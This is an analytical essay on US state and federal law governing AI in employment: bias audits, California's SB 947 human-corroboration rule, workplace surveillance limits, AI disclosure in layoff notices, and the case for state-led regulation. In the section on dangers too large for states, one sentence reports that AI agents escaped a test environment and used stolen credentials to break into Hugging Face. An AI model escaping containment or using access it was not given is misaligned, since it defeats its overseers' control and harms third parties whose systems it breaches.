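TRAIGA's discrimination section protects job applicants, even though the act's definition of "consumer" excludes people acting in an employment context. The section does not use the word "consumer". It protects any "protected class", meaning a group that state or federal civil rights laws protect, and so it covers a woman whom an employer's software rejects. But the act has the attorney general run a website where a "consumer" may complain, and it ties the attorney general's power to demand information from a company to complaints made there. On the face of the text, then, an applicant lacks the standard way of prompting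 an investigation. She cannot sue under the act herself either, because only the attorney general can enforce it.

Texas employers still cannot ignore the 0.67, because the state's older employment discrimination statute recognizes disparate impact, as does Title VII of the federal Civil Rights Act, which covers employers with at least 15 employees. Both laws apply to decisions made with software just as they do to decisions made with a paper test. TRAIGA added little for applicants beyond a new state penalty for deliberate discrimination, which older law already prohibited.

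California's Civil Rights Council took a third approach by issuing regulations on how the existing Fair Employment and Housing Act applies to automated tools, rather than writing a new ban. The regulations took effect on 1 October 2025 (CDF Labor Law, 2026). The act already treats an unjustified disparate impact as discrimination, so the 0.67 would support a claim, and the employer would have to show that the tool is job-related. The regulations make bias testing relevant evidence for either side. A court can consider whether the employer tested the tool, how good, recent and broad the testing was, what the results were and how the employer responded.

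That last item could decide the outcome in the example. If the employer ran the audit, saw 0.67 and adjusted the software before using it again, the audit is evidence in its favor. If it saw 0.67 and carried on, the audit is evidence for the women. If it never tested, the lack of testing also counts against it. California therefore doesn't require an audit but gives employers a reason to do one if they are prepared to act on the result. New York City requires the audit but doesn't require the employer to act on it.

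### Human review: SB 7 and SB 947

Until 2026 no state had a general law on software that decides whom to discipline or fire. California's legislature passed such a bill, SB 7 by Senator Jerry McNerney, in September 2025, but Governor Newsom vetoed it the next month. McNerney then introduced SB 947, which Newsom signed on 30 September 2026. It applies from 1 July 2027. *Legislature Approves No Robo Bosses Act of 2026* (Office of Sen. Jerry McNerney, 2026) described it as the first law of its kind in the country.

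In his veto message, reproduced in the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 947* (2026), Newsom objected to two parts of SB 7. He thought the bill imposed "unfocused notification requirements" on businesses using even harmless tools. He also opposed its limit on customer ratings, which he considered a useful way to reward good workers. HR Dive reported that he expected forthcoming rules from the California Privacy Protection Agency to deal with other parts of the problem. The enrolled text in LegiScan's *Bill Text* (2025) differs from the signed text in GovBuddy's *SB 947* (2026) as follows.

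| | SB 7, vetoed October 2025 | SB 947, signed September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Who is protected | Employees and independent contractors | Employees |
| Notice to workers before use | At least 30 days before a tool is first deployed | None |
| List of all tools in use | Required | None |
| Notice to job applicants | Required | None |
| Customer ratings | Could not be the only or primary input | No limit |
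| Discipline or firing based solely on a tool | Forbidden | Forbidden |
| If a tool is the primary basis | A human reviews the output and any other relevant information | A human must corroborate the decision, or the employer cannot use the output |
| Notice to the worker afterwards | Required | Required |
| Worker's access to data | A copy of the last 12 months' data, once a year | A "meaningful, objective description" of the data |
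| Burden of proof | No special rule | Once someone shows that the employer used a tool, the employer must show that it did not primarily rely on it or that it complied |
| Civil penalty | $500 | $500 per violation |

SB 947 drops most of SB 7's transparency requirements, leaving a rule on discipline and dismissal that is stricter than the one in SB 7, which Newsom vetoed. SB 7 would have let a firing go ahead after a reviewer looked at the software's output and found nothing else relevant, whereas SB 947 bars employers from using the output to discipline or fire a worker unless they can corroborate it.

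For example, a warehouse's software might report in August 2027 that a worker's pace has fallen by 30 percent and recommend dismissing her. Her manager cannot approve the recommendation until someone has checked it against other material, such as a supervisor's evaluation, her personnel file or the data behind the score. If the check shows that she had a faulty scanner for two weeks, the company cannot use the recommendation. If the check supports it, the company can fire her, but it must give her a separate written notice in plain language at the same time. The notice must state that the company relied primarily on an automated tool, that a human corroborated the result and that the company may not retaliate, and it must give a contact. She can then ask for a description of the data about her that the tool used.

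The check may be weaker than it sounds because the statute allows the human to corroborate a decision with the same data that produced it. A manager who opens the scan log will find that the worker was slow, but the log may not mention a problem with the scanner. The version that the Assembly committee analyzed in June 2026 required the reviewer to investigate independently. Lawmakers removed that requirement before the final vote, along with a right to a copy of the data and a ban on basing employment decisions on predictions of a worker's behavior.

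The June draft would have barred employers from using a tool to "predict or take adverse action against" workers for exercising their legal rights. The signed law changed "or" to "and". The committee's analysis describes a product with a "Union Vulnerability Index" that flags groups of workers or locations likely to organize. Under the June wording, the prediction alone would probably have been unlawful. Under the final wording, an employer appears to break this rule only if it also acts against the worker, which labor law generally forbade already.

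Independent contractors lost the most. SB 7 and the June draft of SB 947 would both have covered "deactivation", an app's decision to cut off a driver or courier. Uber and Lyft registered as opponents of that draft. The signed law protects only employees, and a 2020 ballot measure generally treats app-based drivers as contractors. The signed text still uses the word "deactivation" once, in the clause on the burden of proof, apparently as a leftover.

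Even for employees the law is narrow. It does not define "primarily", so an employer can argue that the software was one factor among several, although the employer will have the burden of proof. The law applies to disciplinary and termination decisions, so it does not cover hiring. It probably does not cover the committee's example of delivery vans whose cameras penalized drivers when other cars cut them off, because those drivers lost a bonus. It also does not give workers an express right to sue. The Labor Commissioner or a public prosecutor brings the case and can seek punitive damages and attorney's fees on top of the $500, though a separate California statute lets employees sue for many Labor Code penalties on the state's behalf.

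The two sides argued mostly about how common the problem is. Unions and their allies cited a 2025 ResumeBuilder survey in which 60 percent of managers said they used AI for critical decisions about workers, and a fifth of those let it decide with no human input. ResumeBuilder sells résumé services, and its poll is thin support for a claim about workplaces in general. A coalition led by the California Chamber of Commerce replied that the bill covered low-risk tools and that any misstep would bring costly litigation. The later amendments addressed much of that complaint by dropping contractors and the behavioral predictions, and by letting employers use tools for scheduling, pay and task assignment without any new notice.

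Unions also won laws that reserve certain work for people. According to the California Federation of Labor Unions (2026), the bills Newsom signed in September include AB 1979, which keeps licensed professionals in charge of clinical decisions, SB 928, which prevents the California State University from replacing faculty with AI, and AB 2148, which requires public school employees and contractors to be human. The federation also lists a law on layoff notices. CalMatters' *On AI, Newsom gives labor only some of what it demanded* (2026) reported on the day of the signings that Newsom had so far not signed several other AI bills labor leaders wanted, including two meant to protect health care workers.

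### California's privacy rules

The California Privacy Protection Agency issued the regulations that Newsom had in mind when he vetoed SB 7. Employers already using automated tools must comply with them by 1 January 2027. The regulations apply only to businesses covered by the state's consumer privacy act, mainly those with more than about $26 million in annual revenue or with data on at least 100,000 Californians. But they cover many more decisions than SB 947 does, including hiring, pay, promotion and the assignment of work.

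The rules apply when a tool replaces or substantially replaces human judgment. They do not apply if a person who knows how to interpret the output reviews it along with other relevant information and has the authority to change the decision. Otherwise the employer must give notice before using the tool, explain on request how the tool reached its result, and let people opt out or appeal to a human who can overturn the decision. In hiring, an employer can refuse opt-outs if it uses the tool only to judge whether someone can do the job, and the tool works for that purpose and does not discriminate unlawfully.

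The same employer can therefore fall under SB 947 for some decisions and the privacy rules for others. A large retailer whose software rejects applicants without human review must follow the privacy rules, while SB 947 does not apply because it does not cover hiring. If the retailer's managers properly review every dismissal the software recommends, the privacy rules do not apply to those decisions, but the retailer must still give the workers an SB 947 notice. To limit paperwork, the legislature exempted employers that give this notice from substantially similar notice rules in other state laws, but not from the privacy agency's regulations.

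### Limits on surveillance

Two other bills that Newsom signed on 30 September restrict how employers gather data. AB 1883 forbids them to use AI surveillance tools on employees to recognize or predict emotional states or to collect neural data, which are measurements of nervous system activity. For example, a call center could not run software that grades how cheerful its agents sound. The text in GovBuddy's *AB 1883* (2026) protects only employees, so it does not stop a company from analyzing an applicant's expression in a video interview, which Illinois allows only with consent. It also allows employers to use surveillance tools "to ensure safety". A trucking company could argue that this permits a camera that detects when a driver is angry, but the statute is unclear on this point.

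In April 2026, the bill also barred inferences from the way a person walks and limited facial recognition to unlocking devices and secure areas, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection. The final version has neither rule. The Senate Appropriations Committee also removed workers' right to sue, according to the California Hospital Association's *Bill Tracker*. That leaves enforcement mainly to the Labor Commissioner and public prosecutors, with penalties of up to $500 per violation.

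AB 1331 was narrowed even more. An earlier version, described in the Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 1331*, covered bathrooms, locker rooms, changing areas, breakrooms, lactation spaces and cafeterias. The law, as given in GovBuddy's *AB 1331* (2026), covers only bathrooms. Employers may not monitor employees there, and employees may leave tracking devices outside, unless the law requires them to remain available during breaks. An employer can still require a badge or personal alarm that has no camera, microphone or built-in AI, and may record that someone entered and left. The law applies to almost any monitoring device, though the labor federation presents it as a ban on AI surveillance. California already prohibited audio and video recording in workplace bathrooms, so AB 1331 mainly adds a limit on other trackers.

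Neither act sets a start date, so both should take effect on 1 January 2027 under the state's usual rule, which *California Closes Legislative Session with Significant AI and Privacy Developments* describes.

### Massachusetts relies on older law

Massachusetts has no statute on AI in employment. In April 2024 its attorney general, Andrea Campbell, issued an advisory explaining that the state's existing consumer protection, civil rights and data privacy laws apply to AI as they do to any other technology. Its position on discrimination is close to Illinois's. It says the state's anti-discrimination law covers algorithmic decisions whose purpose or effect is to disadvantage people because of a protected characteristic. Under that reading, an employer using the tool that advanced 20 percent of women and 30 percent of men could face liability in Massachusetts as well as Illinois. But the advisory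 is only the attorney general's reading of the law. It does not bind courts, and it gives employers no new duty to disclose, test or review anything.

Older statutes can apply to AI in unexpected ways. In 2024 a federal judge let a job applicant's case against the pharmacy chain CVS go forward. He had recorded a video interview and claimed that software had scored his facial expressions for traits such as integrity. He argued that this amounted to a lie detector test, which Massachusetts has long forbidden employers to use in hiring. The judge did not decide whether he was right.

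Massachusetts legislators filed bills for the 2025–2026 session that would go further. The most ambitious, An Act Fostering Artificial Intelligence Responsibility, would regulate both electronic monitoring and automated employment decisions. None had become law by the end of September 2026. At that time, Chrissy Lynch, president of the Massachusetts AFL-CIO, cited California's signings to argue that it was time for Massachusetts to act. The workplace bills face the same January 2027 deadline as the state's other pending AI bills.

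## Layoff notices that must mention AI

When an employer closes a plant or cuts a whole department, layoff-notice laws require it to warn its workers and the government in advance. Maine had such a law by 1971, and Congress passed a national version in 1988. Since 2025, New York, Connecticut and California have begun to require employers to disclose whether the job losses are due to AI or other technology.

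### From Maine to the WARN Act

Maine passed "An Act Providing Notice or Severance Pay by Employers" in 1971, according to the Maine Legislature's *Maine's "Plant Closing" Law*. In 1981 it added an act on notifying employees when a plant leaves the state. Wisconsin followed in the 1970s. Massachusetts acted in 1984 but relied mostly on voluntary notice and on help for people who had lost their jobs.

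Employers resisted even these modest laws. The Fort Halifax Packing Company, which had closed a poultry plant in Maine, argued that federal laws on employee benefits and labor relations preempted the state's severance rule. The Supreme Court upheld the rule in 1987 by five votes to four. The majority reasoned that the federal benefits statute regulates benefit plans, and that an employer does not need a plan to make a single payment when a plant closes.

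Senators Howard Metzenbaum and Edward Kennedy wanted a much stronger law than the one that passed. Early proposals would have required up to 180 days' notice, depending on how many people stood to lose their jobs, and consultation with workers' representatives and local officials on ways to save the jobs. A senator recalled in *Senate Hearing 110-945* that supporters gave up much of this to get some protection into law. They attached a 60-day notice requirement to the 1988 trade bill, which President Reagan vetoed, partly because of that requirement. Congress then passed the requirement separately, and Reagan let it become law without signing it.

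The Worker Adjustment and Retraining Notification (WARN) Act generally applies to employers with at least 100 full-time employees. An employer must give notice if it closes a site and 50 or more people lose their jobs, or if it lays off 500 or more people at a site. A layoff of 50 to 499 people counts only if they make up at least a third of the site's workforce. The employer must notify the workers or their union, and state and local officials, in writing 60 days ahead. An employer with 400 people at one site could therefore lay off 130 of them without notice, and Barnes & Thornburg's *The State of Employment Law* observes that employers regularly limit layoffs to 49 people to avoid the act.

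The WARN Act sets minimum federal requirements for layoff notice. Under its savings clause, the rights it grants are "in addition to, and not in lieu of" workers' other rights, so states can require longer notice, cover smaller employers or add severance pay. The federal and state notice periods run at the same time, so an employer subject to both the federal 60-day requirement and New York's 90-day requirement gives 90 days' notice in total.

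Many states have used that freedom, though some of their laws have had little effect. Barnes & Thornburg lists 13 states with their own notice laws. K&L Gates lists 16, partly because it includes Michigan and Minnesota, where compliance is voluntary. Both lists include California and Illinois, and neither includes Texas. Portz (1995), in *Plant Closings and Advance-Notice Laws*, judged the enforcement of notice laws weak and limited.

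A 2016 Maine act had the stated purpose of conforming the state's rules on closings and mass layoffs to federal law while strengthening severance pay. A covered employer that closes a site in Maine now owes workers both 60 days' notice and a week's severance pay for each year of service, according to J. J. Keller's *Plant closing Maine*. Federal law requires the notice, which Congress borrowed from the states, but not the severance pay.

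### Three states, three tests

New York was the first state to add AI to its layoff notices. Governor Hochul proposed the change in January 2025, and it took effect that March, according to Bloomberg Law's *New York State Seeks Data on Layoffs Tied to AI* (2025). The state's form now has a checkbox about "technological innovation or automation", and employers that tick it must name the technology. The legislature did not amend the state's WARN Act, so the question appears only on the form.

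Connecticut's SB 5, enacted as *Public Act No. 26-15* (Connecticut General Assembly, 2026), requires any employer that sends the state a federal WARN notice on or after 1 October 2026 to disclose whether the job losses are "related to" its use of AI or another change in technology. Employers must send this disclosure to the state labor department in a form that the labor commissioner decides. The section sets no penalty for a wrong answer. The act also commissions a University of Connecticut study, due by 1 January 2027, on how the state could track job losses associated with AI.

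California's SB 951, which Governor Newsom signed on 30 September 2026, requires the most detail. It applies to a mass layoff, relocation or closure "caused in whole or in substantial part" by AI or other automated technology that replaces or automates jobs. Under the text in GovBuddy's *SB 951* (2026), the employer must put "This notice is for a technology displacement" at the top of the notice. The employer must then give the number, occupation and location of the jobs lost to the technology, the functions it will take over and the type of system. The state must publish summaries of these notices and quarterly totals. Under the state's usual rule, the act should take effect on 1 January 2027.

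| | New York | Connecticut | California |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest employer covered | 50 full-time employees | 100 full-time employees, under the federal act | 75 employees at the site |
| Smallest layoff covered | 25, if a third of the site; otherwise 250 | 50, if a third of the site; otherwise 500 | 50 within 30 days |
| Notice period | 90 days | 60 days | 60 days |
| Technology's role | Unclear: "related to", "contributed to" or "a reason", in different accounts | "related to" | "in whole or in substantial part" |
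| Detail required if yes | The technology | None in the statute | Jobs, functions and type of system |
| Who receives the answer | State labor department | State labor department | Workers, the state and local officials |

The differences in wording matter. Suppose an insurer has a claims office with 300 full-time employees in each of the three states and lays off 120 people at each office. Of those 120 jobs, 105 are cut because the insurer lost a large customer, and 15 because it bought AI software that drafts letters to claimants.

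In Connecticut the insurer should answer yes, since some of the layoffs are clearly related to its use of AI. In California it could probably leave AI out of the notice. The statute does not define "substantial part", but 15 jobs out of 120 is one in eight, and most of the layoff would have happened anyway. If the software accounted for 60 of the jobs, the insurer would have to label the layoff a technology displacement in the notice's heading and describe those 60 jobs.

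The insurer's answer in New York is harder to predict, because published accounts of the question differ. Gutstein and Uddin (2025), in *New York Amends WARN Act to Require Disclosure of AI-Related Layoffs*, say the question is whether the job losses are "related to" the technology, while Entrepreneur says it is whether the technology is a reason for them. Under either reading, the insurer should answer yes for 15 jobs. But it would leave the box blank if it took the question to mean the main or only reason.

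The tests also differ when AI causes layoffs but doesn't do the work of the people laid off. If the insurer cut 120 jobs to pay for an AI system in another department, Connecticut's test might still cover the layoff because the cuts relate to the insurer's use of AI, but California's would not because it requires the technology to replace or automate the positions.

Smaller layoffs can fall outside two of the three schemes. An employer that laid off 30 people from an office of 60 would have to file in New York. In Connecticut, it would not have to give federal notice, so it would not have to answer the AI question. In California, the office would be too small to be covered.

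SB 951 began as a much more ambitious bill. CalMatters' *SB 951* (2026) shows that it first would have required a separate 90-day notice for technological layoffs of 25 workers, or of a quarter of the workforce if that was fewer. Larger employers would also have had to give those workers the first chance at other jobs in the company. By June, according to Reuters (2026), the notice period was 60 days, the threshold was 50 workers, and the bill covered only layoffs caused "in whole" by the technology. Under that wording, the insurer could have avoided the AI notice even though software accounted for 60 of the 120 job cuts, because the lost customer accounted for the rest. The final act gives workers no new right to stay or transfer, but its test of cause is broader than the June version's.

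The legislature also dropped a rule that would have made employers notify the state when they permanently stopped hiring for a job because of AI. California will instead study AI's effects on hiring and report by 1 January 2028, and the report may include recommendations for such a notice. Without the rule, AI's effect on employment will be much harder to measure, because a company that uses software to replace workers who quit has no mass layoff to report.

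### No employer in New York ticked the box

New York has the only record of any length, and as of May 2026 no notice in it had given AI as a reason, according to National Law Review's *New York WARN Act* (2026). Government Technology's *How many companies in N.Y. have reported replacing employees with AI?* had earlier found the same in more than 750 notices from 162 employers, filed in a little under a year and affecting nearly 28,300 workers. The filers included Amazon, Goldman Sachs and Morgan Stanley, all of which had discussed adopting AI tools, according to HR Grapevine's *WARN filings* (2026).

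The zero probably reflects how the question is asked more than what caused the layoffs. The checkbox covers automation of every kind, including robots and ordinary software, and it is hard to believe that none of it played any part in nearly 28,300 job losses. AI itself may still have caused few mass layoffs in the state, and the other reasons employers gave, including economic conditions, the end of a contract, bankruptcy, a sale and relocation, may well be true.

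National Law Review points to several ways an employer might misread the question. The statute does not mention the question, so a company may doubt that it has to answer, although Gutstein and Uddin call the checkbox mandatory. The state also has not defined "technological innovation or automation" or made clear whether the technology must be the sole cause of the layoffs. Each of these doubts gives an employer that would rather not answer yes a reason to leave the box empty.

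Employers also have reasons to misreport. When Hochul announced the plan, Bloomberg Government's *AI's Power to Replace Workers Faces New Scrutiny, Starting in NY* (2025) warned that companies might be reluctant to admit that AI had cost jobs. Employers that admit it face bad publicity and more paperwork, and a false denial is hard to disprove. Yet employers seem willing to mention AI in other settings. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, in its analysis of SB 951, noted recent reports that employers were increasingly citing AI as a reason for cuts. A company may want investors to think that AI has made it more efficient and still tell a labor department that it cut jobs because business was slow.

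California's more detailed notice would make it harder for employers to falsely blame layoffs on AI, because they would have to name the functions and the type of system involved. It would do less to stop employers from wrongly leaving AI out, since an employer that decides AI was not a substantial cause would not have to say so in its notice. The existing penalty of up to $500 a day is for failing to notify state and local officials, and SB 951 does not make clear whether it would apply to a notice that omits the AI details.

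New York legislators introduced two bills in 2026 that would go further than the checkbox. One would require companies that do business in the state and have more than 100 employees, or that are publicly traded, to report every year on AI's effects on their hiring and layoffs, including jobs they left unfilled. The other, the automation displacement protection act, uses the same "in whole or in substantial part" wording as California. It would give displaced workers 90 days of continued work, equivalent pay or retraining, and impose penalties of up to $10,000 a day for willful violations.

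### The proposals in Congress

Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Mark Warner, a Democrat, introduced the *AI-Related Job Impacts Clarity Act* in November 2025. It would require publicly traded companies and federal agencies to report to the Labor Department every quarter, separately from WARN notices. The department would decide which large private companies must also report. Employers would count the people they had laid off, hired or begun retraining for reasons "substantially due to" AI, and the vacancies they had decided not to fill. The department would publish the results within 60 days of the end of each quarter.

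Under the bill, employers would therefore report the hiring decisions that California's legislature left out of SB 951. They would also count people instead of classifying a layoff as a whole. The insurer, if publicly traded, would report the 15 jobs that went to the software, even though they were a small part of the 120. But the bill sets no penalty for failing to report, and employers would still judge for themselves what was "substantially due to" AI.

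The two senators gave different reasons for wanting the data. In Office of Sen. Mark Warner's *Warner, Hawley to Introduce Bipartisan Legislation to Track Number of Jobs Lost* (2025), Warner argued that policymakers needed to know which jobs were disappearing and where new ones were emerging. Hawley was more alarmed, citing projections that AI could push unemployment to between 10 and 20 percent within five years. Representatives Steven Horsford and Sara Jacobs, both Democrats, and James Moylan, a Republican from Guam, introduced a House version in June 2026. Horsford worried that companies were using AI as "cover to push workers out", according to the Office of Rep. Steven Horsford's *Horsford Introduces Legislation to Protect Workers from AI-Driven Layoffs* (2026). If so, the quarterly reports could overstate AI's effects, which New York's form may understate.

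The Great American AI Act, the draft that Obernolte and Trahan released in June 2026, would follow the states more closely by adding AI to the federal WARN notice itself. According to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary*, an employer would have to disclose when AI was a "substantial factor" in a mass layoff that already requires notice. The employer would also have to describe the AI and its use, estimate the percentage of job losses attributable to it, and list any retraining offered beforehand. If AI accounted for 15 of the insurer's 120 job losses, that would probably not be enough to trigger the disclosure. If it accounted for 60, the insurer would report 50 percent.

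This disclosure would apply in states such as Texas, where only the federal notice is required. It would not displace state rules, because the draft's preemption clause expressly exempts state laws on using AI and the WARN Act's savings clause protects state notice laws. An employer in California would then have to apply both "substantial factor" and "substantial part" to the same layoff, but the phrases are similar enough that the result would usually be the same.

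DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) explained that Obernolte and Trahan released their text as a discussion draft, not a formal bill. The summary of the FRONTIER Act, another federal AI bill from July 2026, lists no layoff notice requirement.

A bill to widen the WARN Act could matter as much as any new question about AI. The Fair Warning Act would cover employers with 50 or more employees, including part-timers, or an annual payroll of at least $2 million, according to Law and the Workplace's *Congress Proposes Major Overhaul of WARN* (2026). It would also lower the number of job losses that triggers a notice. If it passed, Connecticut's AI question would extend to these smaller employers without a new state law, because SB 5 applies to any employer that must file notice under the federal act, "as amended from time to time".

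## The case for letting the states lead

Most people who want the states to lead on AI accept that Congress may eventually legislate, but they object to it blocking state laws before it has passed protections of its own. Republicans hold this view as well as Democrats. In June 2025 seventeen Republican governors, led by Sarah Huckabee Sanders of Arkansas, asked congressional leaders to drop the ten-year moratorium. That November, 36 attorneys general wrote to oppose a second attempt, according to the National Association of Attorneys General's *Bipartisan coalition of 36 state attorneys general opposes federal ban*. President Trump then tried to achieve much the same by executive order. *Massachusetts Legislators Announce Opposition to AI Regulation Moratorium Order* (2025), from Senator Michael Moore's office, lists two Democratic governors, Gavin Newsom and Tony Evers, and two Republicans,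 Ron DeSantis and Spencer Cox, among the order's opponents.

### The letter of June 2026

On 16 June 2026, 203 legislators from 42 states asked Congress to drop the three-year preemption from the Great American AI Act, a draft bill by Representatives Obernolte and Trahan. Senator Michael Moore, a Massachusetts Democrat, and Louis Blessing, an Ohio Republican, led the effort. The signers were 104 Democrats, 98 Republicans and one independent, according to *203 Legislators Announce Opposition to Proposed AI Regulation Moratorium Policy* (2026), from Moore's office.

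The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) helped to write the text, whose signers object that the draft would override state laws on developing any AI model without a federal framework to replace them. They thought these would include rules on models trained on copyrighted works and rules against building AI that discriminates against workers or homebuyers, among others. They also expected technology companies to use the clause in court against laws that Congress had not meant to override.

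Several signers were defending their own legislation, including Alex Bores, who sponsored New York's RAISE Act, and Robert Rodriguez, who sponsored Colorado's 2024 law on algorithmic discrimination. Vermont accounted for 28 signatures, California for one, and Texas and Florida for none. The letter is good evidence that opposition crosses party lines, but the country has about 7,400 state legislators, so it is weak evidence of what most of them think.

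Some of the criticism came from Trahan's home state, Massachusetts. Thirteen members of the Massachusetts Joint Committee on Advanced Information Technology, the Internet and Cybersecurity (2025) had written to the state's congressional delegation about the ten-year moratorium. They warned that their constituents would become "test subjects" for unregulated systems, and that after ten years the industry would resist any regulation of its entrenched products. *Massachusetts Legislators Announce Opposition to Federal AI Regulation Moratorium* (2025), from Senator Michael Moore's office, lists Trahan, a Democrat, among the letter's recipients.

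A year later, Moore and his House co-chair, Tricia Farley-Bouvier, objected to Congresswoman Lori Trahan's own draft and took their concerns to her, according to Axios' *Trahan faces progressive pushback over federal AI regulation plan* (2026). Moore joined other state lawmakers in warning that a federal framework could gut Massachusetts consumer protections, including data privacy laws. Trahan replied that her plan would reshape state power rather than strip it away. Federal law would govern how companies develop models, while states would keep control over how anyone uses them, including cases of discrimination, deception and harm to consumers. In an op-ed summarized by her office in *Why Congress Must Lead on AI Standards*, she also credited the states with prompting Congress to act.

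Broadband Breakfast reports that by November she had moved toward her critics and wanted a federal law that would leave in place state laws that are more protective. Her party had also won the House by then, so the letter may not have been what changed her position.

### Acting while Congress stalls

The simplest argument for letting the states lead is that they are passing AI laws while Congress mostly isn't. In a June 2025 letter to the Senate, the AFL-CIO (2025) and other unions counted AI bills or regulations in all 50 states and enacted laws in around 40. They called the states "our last line of defense". Moore's office points out that Massachusetts outlawed AI-generated revenge porn almost a year before Congress did. In September 2026, with the midterm elections near, the only AI measure Congress could plausibly pass was a weak one on electricity costs, according to News From The States'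 *'Dumbfounds us all'* (2026).

But quick action in Illinois does nothing for workers in states that have passed no law. In the Economic Policy Institute's *More than 40 organizations call on Congress to center workers* (2026), the AFL-CIO and its allies acknowledge that not all states are acting and ask Congress for a baseline of protection. Massachusetts legislators have fought hard against preemption, but their state has passed no law on frontier models or AI in employment.

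Some dangers also look too large for a state to handle. In July 2026, OpenAI's AI agents escaped a test environment and used stolen credentials to break into Hugging Face, an online library of AI models. California's SB 53 might not require a company to report such an attack if nobody is hurt. ABC News' *23 states urge Congress to regulate AI* (2026) reported that 26 attorneys general told Congress in September that federal oversight was "urgently needed".

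The attorneys general wanted Congress both to regulate testing and to preserve the states' ability to oversee the industry, according to the Illinois Attorney General's *Attorney General Raoul Calls on Congress to Protect Americans with Comprehensive Framework* (2026). Barry Finegold, who sponsored Massachusetts's bill on the largest models, similarly says in Moberg's *Massachusetts lawmaker says AI growth and guardrails can coexist* (2026) that regulation should be a federal priority but that the states should step in. This seems broadly right. A gap in state law is a reason for Congress to fill it, and Congress can do so without voiding existing state laws.

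Supporters of the states also blame the industry for the delay. In *Moratoriums and Federal Preemption of State Artificial Intelligence Laws Pose Serious Risks*, Alvarez (2025) argues that companies that now complain about a patchwork of state laws earlier opposed federal privacy bills that would have given them uniform rules. Their opposition weakens their standing to complain, but it doesn't reduce the cost of complying with differing laws.

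### The ice company and the laboratory

Legislators and unions call the states "laboratories of democracy". The idea comes from a 1932 Supreme Court case, *New State Ice v. Liebmann*. Oklahoma required a license to make and sell ice, which the state could refuse if existing plants already met the need. A licensed company sued Liebmann, who had started to build a plant without a license. The Court struck down the licensing law as a violation of the Fourteenth Amendment. Justice Louis Brandeis dissented, arguing that a state could "serve as a laboratory" and try new policies "without risk to the rest of the country".

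States have taken quite different approaches to AI. Alvarez contrasts Utah, which lets companies test products under relaxed rules, with the broader laws of Colorado and California. If Illinois's outside audits turn out to be expensive and useless, the other 49 states will have avoided a mistake that a federal audit rule would have imposed on the whole country.

Brandeis's dissent gives the states no legal protection from Congress, because he was objecting to judges who struck down state laws. The experiment he defended was also unattractive, since it shielded established ice companies from a new competitor.

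The economist and legal scholar Susan Rose-Ackerman raised a more serious difficulty in *Risk Taking and Reelection* (1980). She argued that states will experiment too little, because each can wait for another to take the risk and then copy whatever works. Suppose, for illustration, that a new AI rule costs the first state $10 million to design, defend in court and repair, and has an even chance of working. If it works, it is worth $12 million to any state that has it, and a state that copies it pays only $2 million.

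- Going first: half of $12 million, minus $10 million, is an expected loss of $4 million.
- Waiting, and copying only if the rule works: half of $10 million is an expected gain of $5 million.

If one state went first and 19 others waited, the 20 together could expect to gain $91 million. But no state acting in its own interest would go first. A governor seeking reelection has even less reason to, because voters at home can punish her if the experiment fails, and the people in other states who benefit if it succeeds can't vote for her.

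Many state AI laws borrow heavily from one another, so their number is weaker evidence against Rose-Ackerman than it first appears. The three frontier laws, for instance, share so much text that California, New York and Illinois are mostly running one experiment. Colorado shows the risk of going first. xAI and the Justice Department both sued over its 2024 law, and before any court had ruled, the state replaced it in May 2026 with a narrower law based on notice. The original never took effect, so nobody learned whether it would have reduced discrimination. According to Broadband Breakfast, the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC) complained that the replacement dropped many of the safety and testing requirements.

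State politicians can gain national attention, a reward that Rose-Ackerman's argument treats as small. Both Bores and Scott Wiener, who wrote California's SB 53, launched campaigns for Congress in 2025. Even if states experiment too little, that is a poor reason to forbid them from experimenting. Her reasoning would better support federal money for states willing to go first.

### Rules for people who cannot vote there

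State AI laws may not meet Brandeis's condition that a state's experiments be "without risk to the rest of the country." Oklahoma's ice law affected people who bought ice in Oklahoma. AI developers usually build one model for the whole country, and most leading American developers are based in California. If a California law changes how a company builds or releases a model, it changes the product for people in Texas, who cannot vote in California. Executive Order 14365 includes a version of this complaint, that some state laws regulate beyond the state's borders.

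The Supreme Court gives states considerable room to pass laws that affect people in other states. In *National Pork Producers v. Ross* (2023), it upheld a California ban on selling pork from tightly confined pigs, even though farmers in other states raise nearly all the pork that Californians eat. The objection that such laws affect people who had no say in them is also weaker against a disclosure law than against a law that controls the product. California's SB 53 makes developers publish safety documents, which Texans can read too. The state's vetoed SB 1047 could have stopped a model's release, and so kept it from Texans whose representatives had no say.

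Congress can overrule California whenever it likes, but defenders of the states who rely on that power are accepting that a body elected by the whole country is the better judge of a rule that affects the whole country. Workplace laws don't raise the same difficulty. When Illinois makes employers tell workers about hiring software, the law governs jobs in Illinois, and an employer can use the same software elsewhere without the notice.

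### Traditional state subjects

States regulated employment, discrimination and consumer protection long before AI, and they have the agencies to do it. The attorneys general who wrote to Congress in November 2025 cited state laws against deceiving voters and consumers, using algorithms to set rents, and making spam calls. Most of the twenty states with comprehensive privacy laws let consumers opt out of high-risk automated decisions. Much seemingly new AI law therefore extends rules that state officials already enforce.

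Alvarez draws on this history to argue that the 2025 moratorium intruded on the powers the Tenth Amendment reserves to the states, which are those the Constitution doesn't give to the federal government. This is probably wrong for private business. Congress has regulated employment discrimination since 1964, and in 1974 it displaced most state laws relating to employee benefit plans. In *Murphy v. NCAA* (2018) the Supreme Court held that Congress may not order state legislatures to pass or not pass laws. But it distinguished such orders from statutes that give private companies a right to operate free of state rules, and it read the federal ban on state regulation of airlines as one of those statutes. A carefully written moratorium could take the same form.

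Alvarez has a stronger argument about the states' own institutions. The moratorium would have kept a legislature from limiting how its own judges use AI to draft opinions, and protection from such a limit is hard to describe as a private company's right.

The history is a better argument that Congress should hold back than that it lacks the power to act. Trahan largely accepted that argument for laws on using AI. It is weaker for the frontier laws, because no state regulated the training of large models before California did. States can reply that they have protected public safety for as long as they have regulated employment, but public safety describes the purpose of the frontier laws better than their subject, the training of large models.

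### Taking laws away without replacing them

The 2025 moratorium offered no federal rules to replace the state ones. The Massachusetts committee thought this especially dangerous because the federal agencies that might have filled the gap were getting weaker, citing the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's withdrawal of planned limits on companies that sell personal data. Senator Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, briefly backed a five-year compromise, then turned against it, saying Congress should first pass its own protections for children and privacy.

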